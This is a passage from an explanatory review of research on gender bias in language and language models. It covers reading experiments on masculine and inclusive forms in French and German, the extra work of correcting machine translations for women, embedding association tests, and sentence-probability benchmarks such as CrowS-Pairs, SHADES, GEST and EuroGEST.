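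The forms rank differently in tasks that present men and women equally often. Körner, Abraham and colleagues (2022) used sentence pairs in *Gender Representations Elicited by the Gender Star Form* and found that judgments tilted towards men after the masculine, tilted somewhat less towards women after the star, and were most balanced after the pair. A form that makes readers think more of women can bring a list of celebrities closer to half and half, because the list would otherwise be mostly men, but it can tilt judgments towards women when the sentences describe athletes or neighbours.

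The gender star may do less for people who are neither women nor men, the group it was designed to include, than it does for women. In *A star is born?*, Kurz and De Mulder (2023) found that readers listed more women after the star than after the masculine form, but very few people who were neither women nor men.

The evidence is mixed on whether neutral nouns avoid favouring either gender. Spinelli, Chevrot and Varnet (2023), in *Neutral is not fair enough*, chose 22 French nouns that have one form for both genders, carry no strong stereotype and begin with a vowel, so that the article *l'* doesn't show gender. Students read a sentence such as *L'élève commençait à réviser* ("The student began to revise") and then judged a continuation beginning with *il* or *elle*. The 47 participants took 1,468 milliseconds on average to accept *il* and 1,594 to accept *elle*, and they accepted 91% of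 the masculine continuations and 84% of the feminine ones.

In a second experiment, with 70 students, the gap in response time was 181 milliseconds after *l'élève* but 21 after *un·e élève*, where a raised dot joins the masculine and feminine articles. The difference in accuracy did not change reliably. The result needs repeating with other materials and readers, because the two versions also differ in meaning ("the student" and "a student") and 108 of the 117 participants across both experiments were women.

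Spinelli and colleagues suggest that readers favour *il* because they usually see nouns like *élève* with a masculine article, or because supposedly neutral words have male associations. The pronouns could also contribute, since *il* can refer to a student of unknown gender and *elle* normally can't. Other French studies they review found little or no male bias after neutral forms. In one, readers estimated that groups described in any of four inclusive ways were between 49.1% and 50.0% women. Spinelli and colleagues suspect that such tasks aren't sensitive enough to detect the bias, or that participants guessed their purpose. Both results could also be right, because a reader might give an even estimate after a moment's thought and still process *il* faster.

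A male bias can also appear where the grammar has no gendered form. *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns*, a 2025 review, reports this bias for neutral expressions such as "the applicant" and for the genderless pronouns of Finnish and Turkish. If a developer replaces masculine forms with neutral ones, grammar no longer contributes to the bias, but readers may still imagine a man.

### Official rules

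Institutions disagree about which forms are correct or desirable, sometimes within one country. The Académie française, which advises on French usage, declared in 2002 that writing role names in both the masculine and the feminine was "useless" and disrupted reading. France's High Council for Equality between Women and Men disagrees, and has promoted contracted forms such as *un·e* since 2015. Gygax and colleagues answer the objection about disrupted reading with a 2007 experiment, in which readers slowed down at the first paired or shortened form in a text but were back to normal speed by the second.

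According to the same 2009 review, Swiss federal legal documents had to use alternatives to the masculine in German but could use neutral or masculine forms in French. Norway went further towards neutral nouns. Over about thirty years, it largely stopped using feminine endings for people, so the old masculine became the common form. Norwegian students born after the change still tended to read roles without a stereotype as male, though for other roles they followed the stereotype.

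Brohmer and colleagues report that the Council for German Orthography regards the capital I as a departure from the spelling norm but not as wrong in itself. The Swiss Federal Chancellery and an Austrian ministry have published guides to inclusive German, but by 2024 the governments of Bavaria and Lower Austria had restricted inclusive language in public institutions. Many such rules ban the capital I and the star and recommend pairs or neutral wording.

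Brohmer and colleagues object that these rules favour the forms that brought the fewest additional women to mind. The criticism is fair if the aim is to make women more visible. If the aim is an even balance, the sentence experiment by Körner and colleagues supports the pair, which the rules allow. But pairs leave out nonbinary people, whom writers can at least acknowledge by using the star.

These differences make it harder to use convention as a reference standard. Grammar may allow the generic masculine, but a translator working for a public body must also follow that body's rules. A Bavarian office and a university that prefers the gender star would need different German translations of the same English sentence, and a system can't infer the right one from the language alone.

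### What reading experiments can show about harm

These experiments change only the form of the noun in a sentence, so they can show that a masculine noun affects interpretation. This makes them good evidence against treating the generic masculine as neutral by definition. They are much weaker evidence about the harm a translation system does, because there is no obvious way to convert a difference of 126 milliseconds into lost opportunities, and readers of a whole document usually have more context than two isolated sentences provide.

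The mechanism is also uncertain. Brohmer and colleagues note that a paired form might bring women to mind automatically, or might lead participants to decide that they should include some. They also caution that results for celebrities may not apply to doctors or engineers, whom people know personally.

Experiments on jobs come closer to practical consequences. In a 2005 French study that Gygax and colleagues review, pupils aged 14 and 15, boys as well as girls, felt more capable of training for a job when its description used both masculine and feminine forms. Brohmer and colleagues cite another experiment in which men seemed more suitable than women for high-status positions when the advertisement used a masculine title, but not when it used a pair, though they also cite conflicting evidence. These studies measured confidence and ratings, so they make harm to careers plausible but don't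 demonstrate it. Attributing such harm to a particular system would also require knowing how often people read its masculine forms and what they would have read otherwise.

### The cost of correcting a translation

One harm that is easier to measure is the extra work for a woman who translates her biography into Italian and may have to correct masculine forms that a man could leave alone. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) had 88 people correct Google Translate output so that it referred either to women or to men. Most were professional translators, and 14 were Italian high-school students. The participants corrected each set of 250 sentences once into each gender. Nobody saw the same sentence twice, and each person worked on both genders to even out individual differences in speed.

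| Editors and text | Total time, feminine / masculine (hours:minutes) | Sentences edited, feminine / masculine |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, Italian, gender clear in the English | 2:58 / 2:11 | 142 / 83 |
| Professionals, Italian, ambiguous first-person talks | 2:33 / 1:27 | 226 / 58 |
| Professionals, Italian, ambiguous biographies | 2:38 / 0:57 | 243 / 70 |
| Professionals, Spanish, ambiguous biographies | 2:13 / 1:13 | 242 / 93 |
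| Professionals, German, ambiguous biographies | 2:12 / 0:30 | 228 / 40 |
| Students, Italian, ambiguous biographies | 2:08 / 0:29 | 242 / 38 |

On average, the feminine versions took 2 hours 27 minutes and the masculine versions 1 hour 8 minutes. The feminine versions needed about 12.7 edits per 100 words, roughly 3.2 times the 4.0 for the masculine, although the figure in the paper's introduction is four times. The gap was smallest when the English made the gender clear, but even then the feminine versions took 36% longer. The students mostly ignored other errors, so their figures come closest to isolating the work caused by gender.

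A masculine translation of the ambiguous sentences would pass the generic masculine standard, but it would still leave a woman with more work than a man. This harm doesn't depend on what readers imagine.

The financial cost is less certain, because Savoldi and colleagues calculated it from a price list instead of observing payments. They used the average of the three Italian sets corrected by professionals, about 5,600 English words. With prices based on the amount of editing, the feminine version would cost €202.63 and the masculine €177.30. The difference arises only because the feminine average of 10.92 edits per 100 words is just above a price threshold at 10. In two of the three sets the feminine rate was about 8, so the price would be the same for both genders. Under a flat rate per word, the customer would pay the same for both and the translator would do the extra work unpaid.

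Every sentence in the study contained at least one word that needed a gender, as is common in biographies and CVs but not in most writing. The participants also knew which gender to look for. Ordinary users might overlook a wrong ending, which would save them time, but they would send out a text that misdescribes them. The study tested only one system and didn't include people who wanted neutral or nonbinary forms.

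Savoldi and colleagues also checked whether an automatic score could have predicted the extra work. They used BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference, and compared each output with a feminine and a masculine reference. The size of the gap between the two scores correlated only weakly with the gap in editing (−0.19) and the gap in time (−0.18).

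## Word embeddings: separating grammatical gender from stereotype

Many early bias tests used word embeddings, which needed neither readers nor translations. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program learns from a word's neighbours in a large body of text, so words that appear in similar surroundings get similar numbers. "Nurse" ends up close to "she" if writers often use the two together. In Spanish, nouns of the same gender also end up close to each other, because they share articles and adjective endings. A test for stereotypes has to separate the effect of stereotype from this effect of grammar.

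### How an association test works

The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The dot product *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. The length |*a*| is the square root of the sum of *a*'s squared entries. The cosine is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for lists that point in opposite directions.

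Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan built the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) on this measure in 2017. They adapted it from a psychological test that times how quickly people pair words. As *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019), an early multilingual extension, explains, each test needs two sets of target words and two sets of attribute words. The targets might be career words and family words, and the attributes male words and female words. Each target word *w* gets a score:

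*s*(*w*) = average cosine with the male words − average cosine with the female words

The researcher adds up the scores of the career words and subtracts the scores of the family words. A large positive result means career words are closer to the male words than family words are. To check whether chance could explain the result, the researcher reshuffles the career and family words between the two sets many times and counts how often the difference is as large.

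An invented example shows what happens with a table. Suppose a program counts how often four Spanish nouns appear next to *la* or *el* (both "the"), near *madera* ("wood") and near *habla* ("speaks").

| Noun | *la* | *el* | *madera* | *habla* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *mesa*, "table" (feminine) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| *escritorio*, "desk" (masculine) | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| *mujer*, "woman" | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
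| *hombre*, "man" | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

Every list has a Euclidean length of 5. The cosine of *mesa* with *mujer* is 16/25, or 0.64, and with *hombre* it is 0, so *mesa* scores −0.64, which is strongly female. *Escritorio* scores +0.64. Only the article connects tables with women in the counts. In English, "the" would replace both *la* and *el*, and "table" would have a cosine of 0.64 with both "woman" and "man", giving a score of 0.

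The same effect could distort a whole WEAT. If the career words included *el salario* ("salary") and *el negocio* ("business"), and the family words included *la familia* and *la casa* ("house"), grammar alone could produce a gap that looks like a stereotype.

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries that are not simple counts, but they have the same problem. *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg, 2019) scored Italian nouns by how much closer they were to *lui* ("he") than to *lei* ("she"). *Zuppa* ("soup") scored −0.079 and *secolo* ("century") 0.073. On the equivalent English scale, "nurse" scored −0.10 and "manager" 0.06. Scores from separately trained embeddings aren't strictly comparable, but "soup" scored almost as female in Italian as "nurse" did in English.

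Gonen and colleagues also compared 529 pairs of nouns for things, using the English translations as a control. In Italian, the average cosine was 0.442 for pairs with the same gender and 0.385 for pairs with different genders, a gap of 0.057, compared with 0.009 for the English translations. In German, the gap was 0.076, compared with 0.043 for the English translations. Onnis and Lim found the same tendency across 26 languages with grammatical gender. It persisted when they compared words for the same object, so cultural associations with the object can't easily explain it. "Spoon", for example, is masculine in Italian (*cucchiaio*) and feminine in Spanish (*cuchara*).

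Grammar can also have a larger effect than the stereotype under study. In *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, McCurdy and Serbetci (2020) ran the career-and-family test and a second version that replaced the career and family words with masculine and feminine nouns for objects such as the moon and the sun. The grammatical associations in the second test were stronger than the stereotypical associations in the first.

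### The two-direction method

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, tried to subtract the grammatical part of gender. They used Spanish and French fastText embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, and treated gender as a direction in the space those numbers define.

They began with pairs such as *mujer* and *hombre*, subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, and extracted the direction, *p*, that the differences had most in common. This direction represents people's gender. For grammatical gender, they collected about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns, mostly for things, and found the direction, *g*, that best separates the two groups. On nouns they had held back for testing, *g* predicted the correct gender 92% of the time in Spanish and 83% in French.

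The two directions overlapped, with a cosine of 0.389. That is unsurprising, because *mujer* is a feminine noun as well as a word for a woman. Zhou and colleagues removed the overlap by subtracting from *p* the part that lies along *g*, where both have a length of 1:

*p*′ = *p* − (*p* · *g*) *g*

They then placed Spanish words along both directions. Nouns for things, such as those for "map" and "spoon", lay close to zero on *p*′, as they should. Masculine and feminine job titles lay on opposite sides of zero on both directions. The two groups were about equally far from zero on *g*, but the feminine titles were farther from zero than the masculine ones on *p*′.

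To measure this imbalance, Zhou and colleagues compared the WEAT scores of the two forms of each title. Suppose *enfermero*, "male nurse", scores +0.10 and *enfermera*, "female nurse", scores −0.30. If grammar moves the two forms equally far in opposite directions, its effect cancels out, and the remaining 0.20 is the bias. Across all the titles, the imbalance totaled 3.69 in Spanish and 2.34 in French, both too large to attribute to chance. The Spanish total covers 58 jobs and the French total only 23, so the figures don't show that bias is worse in Spanish. The French list is short partly because the method can't handle titles with only one form, such as *médecin*, "doctor".

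The general imbalance is weak evidence of stereotyping. *Abogado*, "lawyer", can be a generic masculine, but *abogada* always means a woman, so feminine titles would lie farther from the middle even if nobody had views about which jobs suit women. Differences between jobs are more informative, because the generic masculine applies to all of them. Zhou and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.45 between the Spanish and English scores of individual jobs. "Nurse" and "mathematician" leaned the same way in both languages, while "chef" did not. Most English job titles have no gender, so this agreement suggests that the Spanish scores reflect some stereotyping.

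The imbalance also affected a simple translation task. Given "good", "doctor" and the feminine *buena*, the embeddings should return *doctora*. On a scale where 1 means the right word always came first, feminine titles scored 0.21 and masculine ones 0.69. The best repair adjusted the English embeddings, then moved the two forms of each title to equal distances from zero. It raised the feminine score to 0.35 and lowered the masculine score to 0.64.

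### An English method that failed in German

BERT, a language model from 2018, represents a word with different numbers in each sentence. Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, tested an English and a German version with 5,400 sentences each, such as "My mother, the firefighter, had a good day at work". They hid "mother" and recorded the probability BERT gave that word, then hid the job as well and recorded the probability of "mother" again. The natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second measures how much the job raises or lowers the chance of "mother", with zero meaning no change.

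They used 60 jobs in three groups, based on women's share of each job in the United States.

| Jobs | English: words for women / men | German: words for women / men |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly done by women | 0.50 / −0.68 | 2.05 / 1.34 |
| Balanced | −0.35 / 0.05 | 2.14 / 1.36 |
| Mostly done by men | −0.83 / 0.16 | 2.14 / 1.46 |

The English scores match the gender make-up of the workforce, except that the balanced jobs are associated more with men. The German scores are nearly the same for all three groups. In *Meine Mutter, die Feuerwehrfrau*, the job title is itself feminine, which makes the word for a woman more likely whatever the job. A score of 2.1 means that the title made that word about eight times as likely.

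Even when the men's score is subtracted from the women's, the method fails in German. The result is 0.71 for women's jobs and 0.68 for men's jobs, compared with 1.18 and −0.99 in English. German BERT may have encoded stereotypes, but the effect of agreement was so strong that the test could not have detected them. Bartl and colleagues concluded that even a closely related language may need its own method.

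### Can one direction hold all of grammatical gender?

The two-direction method assumes that grammar has its own direction, which a researcher can subtract without affecting anything else. The right angle between *p*′ and *g* is not evidence for this assumption, because the subtraction always produces a right angle.

An experiment by Gonen and colleagues shows that a he–she score of zero doesn't mean that grammatical gender has gone. They set the score of every Italian noun for a thing to zero, so that soup no longer counted as female. The nouns still clustered by gender, and the gap in similarity fell only from 0.057 to 0.049. The direction they removed came from words for people, so a direction fitted to nouns might have worked better.

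Changing the text before training worked much better. Gonen and colleagues kept the nouns unchanged but altered the words around them, using feminine forms throughout in Italian and dictionary forms in German. This removed 92% of the excess gap over English in Italian and all of it in German. The method required careful work on each language, because common words such as the Italian articles could still reveal a noun's gender. Simply converting words to masculine forms removed only 35% of the gap in Italian.

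*Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (Xiao and Li, 2026) extended the two-direction method to BERT-type models. It tested BETO for Spanish, CamemBERT for French, and the multilingual models mBERT and XLM-R for both, with about 6,000 nouns per language. The goal was to remove the difference between masculine and feminine nouns for things while keeping the difference between job titles such as *actor* and *actriz*. The simplest method, which subtracts the average feminine noun vector from the average masculine one, worked best. It removed 93% of the gap between nouns for things and kept 82% of the gap between job titles. The technique that Zhou and colleagues had used for *g* removed only 44% and kept 87%.

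These figures are weaker support for a single grammatical direction than they look, because the method partly guarantees them. Removing the line that joins two averages makes the averages coincide, so the method is bound to do well if the gap is a difference between averages, as it appears to be. Xiao and Li's test on held-out nouns shows that the direction carries over to new nouns, but they didn't test whether a program could still work out a noun's gender from the remaining numbers. Their account of the scores is also inconsistent. In one passage they describe measuring the gap along the direction they have just removed, where it would be zero for every word. In another they describe measuring it along the direction for persons, which fits the published figures better.

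Keeping *actor* and *actriz* apart also doesn't measure a stereotype, because one word means a man and the other a woman. A method can separate grammatical gender from the gender of persons perfectly without measuring whether "engineer" leans male. Xiao and Li concluded that short, fixed sentences give the cleanest grammatical direction, but ordinary Wikipedia sentences did better on their combined score in three of the six combinations of language and model.

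### Dutch, Italian and Maltese models

The two-direction method doesn't suit Dutch, whose nouns for things are not divided into masculine and feminine. *Is She Even Relevant?* instead varied the sentence and the job title. It trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books, about 26 million words, and found a direction that separated words like "king" and "queen" with over 92% accuracy. It then checked whether the job title's embedding fell on the male or female side in sentences such as *De vrouw is een loodgieter* ("The woman is a plumber"). The table restates the paper's accuracy figures as the share of titles on the female side.

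| Job and form of title | The subject is a woman | The subject is a man |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly women, unmarked title | 60% | 60% |
| Mostly men, unmarked title | 9% | 7% |
| Mostly women, feminine ending | 97% | not tested |
| Mostly men, feminine ending | 83% | not tested |

With unmarked titles, the subject of the sentence made almost no difference. The job made a difference of over 50 percentage points, which a feminine ending can't explain because the titles in both rows lack one. This comparison separates stereotype from grammar more convincingly than subtracting a direction does. A feminine ending had an even larger effect on men's jobs, raising the share from 9% to 83%.

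The model may still encode that the plumber is a woman, because the test used only the numbers for *loodgieter* and the information could be in those for *vrouw*. The researchers suggest that future tests use invented titles such as *blorateur* and *bloratrice*, because a made-up job has no stereotype and any difference would come from the ending.

In *Detecting Bias and Intersectional Bias in Italian Word Embeddings and Language Models*, Puttick and Kurpicz-Briki (2025) tried averaging the masculine and feminine forms of each Italian job title. With masculine forms alone, the only jobs that fastText placed nearer to women were those with one form for both genders. With both forms listed separately, the jobs most strongly linked to each gender were simply split by their endings. Averaging removed this pattern, though Puttick and Kurpicz-Briki warn that it may blur the meaning. Averaging gave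 extremely skewed results on BERT and GPT-2, a 2019 model that generates text.

They also ran standard WEATs, without averaging. The table gives effect sizes, which can range from −2 to 2. Positive numbers match the stereotype, and asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Stereotype | fastText | Italian BERT | Italian GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and careers, women and family | 1.70* | 0.93* | −0.18 |
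| Men and engineering, women and psychology | 1.22* | 0.09 | −1.21 |
| Men and reason, women and emotion | 0.60 | −1.22 | 1.20* |

FastText fits the stereotypes fairly well. So did the embeddings in an earlier study by Biasion, Fabris and colleagues, *Gender Bias in Italian Word Embeddings*, which found strong gender associations for job words. The newer models show no consistent pattern, and the choice of test can reverse the result for a single model. On reason and emotion, Italian BERT scored −1.22 by WEAT but 0.99 by a version of the probability method that had failed in German. Puttick and Kurpicz-Briki had to apply that method to bare word pairs, because words in full Italian sentences would have to agree in gender.

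Galea and Borg (2025), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, tested two models for Maltese, a Semitic language with gendered nouns and verbs. They used SEAT, a form of WEAT that puts each word into a bland sentence. BERTu, trained only on Maltese, scored 0.53, and the multilingual mBERTu scored 0.54, compared with 0.62 for English BERT. The translated test didn't correct for grammatical gender, so the lower Maltese scores don't show that those models were less biased.

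Galea and Borg then retrained the models on text in which they had swapped words such as "he" and "she", and BERTu's score fell to 0.46. But the swap left verbs and other agreeing words unchanged, and 25.5% of a sample of 200 altered sentences contained grammatical errors. On a two-dimensional map of BERTu's embeddings, *tabib* ("male doctor") and *tabiba* ("female doctor") remained far apart after retraining. Galea and Borg took this as a sign of remaining bias, although some distance is expected because the two words need different agreement. Before retraining, *tabiba* was near the word for "incompetent", which is more worrying, but Galea and Borg acknowledge that reading such maps is subjective.

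### From embeddings to behaviour

All of these tests show what information a researcher can extract from a model, not whether the model uses it. A stereotype in BERTu's embeddings might never affect a translation, and a model whose embeddings pass these tests could still write biased text. The tested models are also smaller and older than current chatbots, and the developers of many chatbots don't give outsiders access to the embeddings.

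Search and classification programs still compare embeddings directly to choose a result. The *Proceedings of the 6th Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2025), edited by Faleńska, Basta and colleagues, include a German example. Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter used embeddings from several companies to match job titles from a survey with standard occupation codes. Changing a title's gender, for example from *Autor* to *Autorin* ("author"), changed the list of five suggested codes for between 54% and 82% of titles, depending on the model. OpenAI's GPT model included the correct code among its suggestions most often, 62% of the time, but its accuracy differed between the genders by up to 18 percentage points. IBM's model included the correct code only 51% of the time but was about equally accurate for both genders.

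## Comparing the probabilities of masculine and feminine sentences

Instead of studying how a model represents single words, a researcher can give it two versions of a sentence and compare their probabilities. A model that generates text does so by predicting the next token again and again, and it can make the same predictions for a sentence that somebody else has written. At each point the researcher records the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. Multiplying these figures gives the probability of the whole sentence:

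*P*(*s*) = *P*(*w*₁) × *P*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × *P*(*w*₃ | *w*₁, *w*₂) × …

Here *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the tokens, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose that after the Slovak word *Som* ("I am") a model gives the masculine *emotívny* a probability of 0.002 and the feminine *emotívna* 0.001. If the sentences are otherwise the same, the masculine version is twice as probable. Since the product of many probabilities is tiny, researchers usually add their logarithms instead of multiplying them.

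With a masked model such as BERT, which predicts hidden words, a researcher hides one word of the sentence at a time and records the probability the model gives that word.

### When one changed word becomes several

CrowS-Pairs, an English test from 2020, has 1,508 sentence pairs covering nine types of bias in the United States. One sentence in each pair is more stereotyped than the other, as in "Women can't drive" and the same sentence about men. The score is the percentage of pairs in which a model assigns the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50 is supposed to mean no bias. The comparison uses only the probabilities of the words that the two sentences share. The test therefore measures whether "can't drive" is more probable with "women" or with "men", regardless of which of those two words is more common.

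French agreement undermines this method, which scores only the words that the two sentences share. *Les femmes sont bavardes* ("women are talkative") and *Les hommes sont bavards* ("men are talkative") share only the words *les* and *sont*, so the score would leave out the word for "talkative" unless the tokeniser happened to split off the stem *bavard*. The paraphrase *parlent à tort et à travers* ("talk without thinking") avoids this problem because it is the same for both genders.

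Névéol, Dupont and colleagues (2022), in *French CrowS-Pairs*, looked for paraphrases like this one whenever a literal translation would make the two sentences in a pair differ by more than one word. They translated by hand and advise against editing machine translations. Sometimes no paraphrase worked, as in a pair that contrasts dyslexia with bad handwriting, where the French possessive has to change along with the noun (*sa dyslexie*, *son écriture*). They also repaired faults in the English pairs, including 64 in which a second change altered the meaning, as in "Women always get into situations" and "Men don't always get into situations". The finished test has 1,677 pairs, including 1,467 translations and 210 pairs based on statements that French volunteers submitted.

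| Masked model | All 1,677 pairs | 321 gender pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CamemBERT (French) | 59.3 | 54.8 |
| FrALBERT (French) | 55.9 | 47.7 |
| FlauBERT (French) | 53.7 | 51.7 |
| Multilingual BERT | 50.9 | 48.0 |

Across all pairs, the three French models scored significantly above 50, but the gender results are much weaker. All four gender scores fall between about 44.5 and 55.5, the range in which a model choosing at random would score 95% of the time on 321 pairs. On the English gender pairs, BERT and RoBERTa both scored 58.4. The French models may have weaker gender stereotypes, but the paraphrases may also have made the stereotypes harder to recognise. The comparison can't separate these explanations, particularly as the models also differ in design and training text.

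A percentage also ignores the size of each preference, so a pair that the model splits 51 to 49 counts as much as one it splits 99 to 1. Steinborn, Dufter and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach and Dataset for Probing Gender Stereotypes*, proposed a measure that keeps more of this information. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. Their dataset adapts CrowS-Pairs to German, Finnish, Indonesian and Thai. According to Gamboa and colleagues, Steinborn's team was among the test makers who replaced pronouns such as Finnish *hän* with names or gendered nouns. This restores a contrast between the two sentences, but it adds a gender that a Finnish speaker could have left out. The result therefore shows whether a model associates a trait with men or women, but not how it handles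 a choice of gender that the grammar requires.

Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues (2025), in *SHADES*, left the agreement in place. Their dataset contains 304 stereotypes in 16 languages, collected by 43 native and fluent speakers, who wrote out the contrasting sentences in full. *Les femmes sont gentilles* ("Women are nice") becomes *Les hommes sont gentils*, with both the noun and the adjective changed. The sentences stay natural, and the scoring has to cope with the extra differences:

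score = (1/|*S*|) log *P*(*S* | *B*) − (1/|*C*|) log *P*(*C* | *B*)

*B* is the opening that the two sentences share, *S* is the set of differing tokens in the stereotyped sentence, and *C* is the corresponding set in the contrast. Dividing by the number of tokens, |*S*| or |*C*|, keeps a sentence from scoring lower merely because its differing part is longer. A positive score favours the stereotype. For "Nail polish is for girls", which had one of the highest English scores, the score compares only the two final words if the contrast ends in "boys".

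The French pair is harder to interpret. Once a model has processed *femmes*, a feminine ending on the adjective is almost certain. If the tokeniser treats that ending as a separate token, its high probability raises the average for the sentence about women, whether or not the model associates women with niceness. The score also includes the probabilities of *femmes* and *hommes*, so a difference in how often each word follows *les* could look like a stereotype.

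Mitchell and colleagues present detailed gender results only for English and Chinese, where adjectives don't agree with nouns, so those results don't test this problem. The highest average was 0.43, for the largest model, Qwen2 with 72 billion parameters (numbers learned in training), on Chinese stereotypes about women. At that average, a differing token in the stereotyped sentence is typically about one and a half times as probable as one in the contrast. Mitchell and colleagues write that every model reflected the stereotypes about both sexes in both languages, but they also report an average of −0.11 for Llama 3 on Chinese stereotypes about men, which slightly favours the contrast.

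### Making the speaker the subject

GEST uses first-person sentences so that the subject is the same in the masculine and feminine versions. In French, a man says *Je suis bavard* and a woman says *Je suis bavarde* ("I am talkative"), so only the adjective changes. In the Slavic languages for which Pikuliak and colleagues designed the test, verbs can also show the speaker's gender, as in Russian, where "I cried" is *ya plakal* for a man and *ya plakala* for a woman.

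The 16 stereotypes came from a workshop with five gender experts and a review of earlier research, which together produced more than 100 candidates. Seven describe women as emotional, gentle, empathetic, neat, social, weak or beautiful. The other nine describe men as tough, self-confident, professional, rational, providers, leaders, childish, sexual or strong.

Five professional translators then wrote about 50 English sentences each for every stereotype. Each sentence had to be gender-neutral in English, require a gender in Slovak and make the choice of gender relevant to the stereotype. Examples include "I like when my hair shines" for beauty and "I am the manager of this company" for leadership. Members of the research team judged which gender each sentence suggested before they knew its intended stereotype, and then judged whether the sentence fitted that stereotype. They removed unsuitable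 sentences and the few that weren't in the first person singular, which left 3,565 of the original 4,002.

To get masculine and feminine versions of each sentence in nine Slavic languages, Pikuliak and colleagues put "He said" or "She said" before it and ran it through machine translation. They kept pairs that differed in exactly one word if both forms of that word began with the same letter. When they checked 160 pairs by hand, 79 of the 80 that the first-letter rule accepted were proper equivalents, and none of the 80 it rejected were. For each model, they also dropped pairs that differed in more than one token, which cut the average from 2,966 pairs per language to fewer than 1,900. This makes the comparison cleaner, but which sentences remain depends on the model's tokeniser.

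Of the five multilingual masked models tested, all but multilingual BERT tended to give masculine forms relatively higher probabilities in sentences about male stereotypes. For those four models, the effect was generally stronger in the Slavic languages than in English. All 33 English models tested also showed the effect. Across the 11 English masked models, GEST scores correlated at 0.95 with scores on WinoBias, which tests stereotypes about jobs. The two tests therefore seem to measure something in common, although they also use a similar method, comparing the probabilities of gendered words in English sentences.

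The ratio of masculine to feminine probabilities may partly reflect a sentence's topic rather than its meaning. Pikuliak and colleagues examined 166 sentences that express male stereotypes, such as men providing for their children, but contain words such as "child" or "family". In English models that generate text, the average ratio was 1.16 for male stereotypes, but only 0.96 for these sentences, the same as for female stereotypes. Negation could cause a similar problem, because "I did not let my emotions take over" expresses toughness but mentions emotions.

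### From nine Slavic languages to most of Europe

EuroGEST covers 30 languages, including English. Rowe and colleagues started with the 20 in which a first-person sentence can reveal the speaker's gender. They added "The man said" or "The woman said" to each English sentence, translated both versions with Google Translate and used COMET to discard poor translations. COMET estimates a translation's quality without a human reference, so if it rated feminine wording lower, it could discard good feminine translations too.

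The remaining pairs were sorted by how much their two translations differed. If the translations were identical, the sentence counted as neutral. If they differed by one or two letters in a single word, they counted as a gendered pair. Pairs that differed by more were discarded. The other nine languages, such as Finnish and Swedish, needed only one translation of each sentence. The result was 14,538 gendered pairs and 56,497 neutral sentences.

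One version of the paper swaps these two totals. That doesn't fit its own data, since every sentence is neutral in the eight languages with the most sentences. Together, those eight must account for well over 14,538 sentences.

About four fifths of the material is neutral and needs an added phrase, such as "he said" or "the woman said", to create a gender contrast. Pronouns don't work in six of the languages, including Finnish, which uses *hän* for both "he" and "she", and Spanish, which doesn't use pronouns in this construction. Neither kind of phrase worked in Turkish, so Rowe and colleagues left it out. They also left out Maltese because its translations were poor and its gender labels were unreliable. The published results cover the other 28 languages.

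Rowe and colleagues attribute the two-letter rule to GEST, but GEST's rule was looser. The Slovak for "scientist" is *vedec* for a man and *vedkyňa* for a woman. GEST's rule would accept that pair because both words begin with *v*, while the two-letter rule would reject it. "I am the manager" fails the two-letter rule in French because *le directeur* and *la directrice* differ in both article and ending. The rule keeps sentences where gender appears in one short ending, but rejects many with gendered job titles or several words that agree in gender. Rejections could be especially common among sentences about leadership and professionalism, which often name a job.

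Identical translations can also be misleading. If Google Translate used *vedec* for both speakers, as a generic masculine, the rule would label the sentence neutral. The test would then add "she said" to a sentence that already contained a masculine noun, and the mismatch could make the feminine version less probable. Professional translators checked 100 sentences per language and found 94.5% of the gender labels correct in the gendered languages, so such errors are not widespread. Any machine-made test benefits from human checks, as the invented Icelandic job titles in GAMBIT+ showed.

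### How EuroGEST calculates its scores

For each version of a sentence, Rowe and colleagues calculate the average log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the sentence's probability divided by its number of tokens, *n*:

*L*(*s*) = (1/*n*) × [log *P*(*w*₁) + log *P*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) + … + log *P*(*w*ₙ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁)]

They then turn the averages for the masculine version, *m*, and the feminine version, *f*, back into probabilities and work out the masculine share:

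masculine rate = exp *L*(*m*) / [exp *L*(*m*) + exp *L*(*f*)] = 1 / [1 + exp(*L*(*f*) − *L*(*m*))]

When the masculine version has the higher average, *L*(*f*) − *L*(*m*) is negative and the rate is above 0.5, as it should be. The formula printed in the paper appears to reverse the subtraction, which would give the feminine share and contradict the paper's definition.

The masculine rate of a stereotype, *q*, is the geometric mean of the rates of its sentences. (A geometric mean multiplies *k* numbers and takes the *k*th root.) A second geometric mean combines the stereotypes about men, and another combines those about women. The stereotype rate compares the two:

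stereotype rate = *q*(male stereotypes) / *q*(female stereotypes)

A stereotype rate of 1 means that the model favours masculine forms equally in both groups, however strongly it favours them overall. A rate above 1 means that it favours them more for traits stereotypically associated with men.

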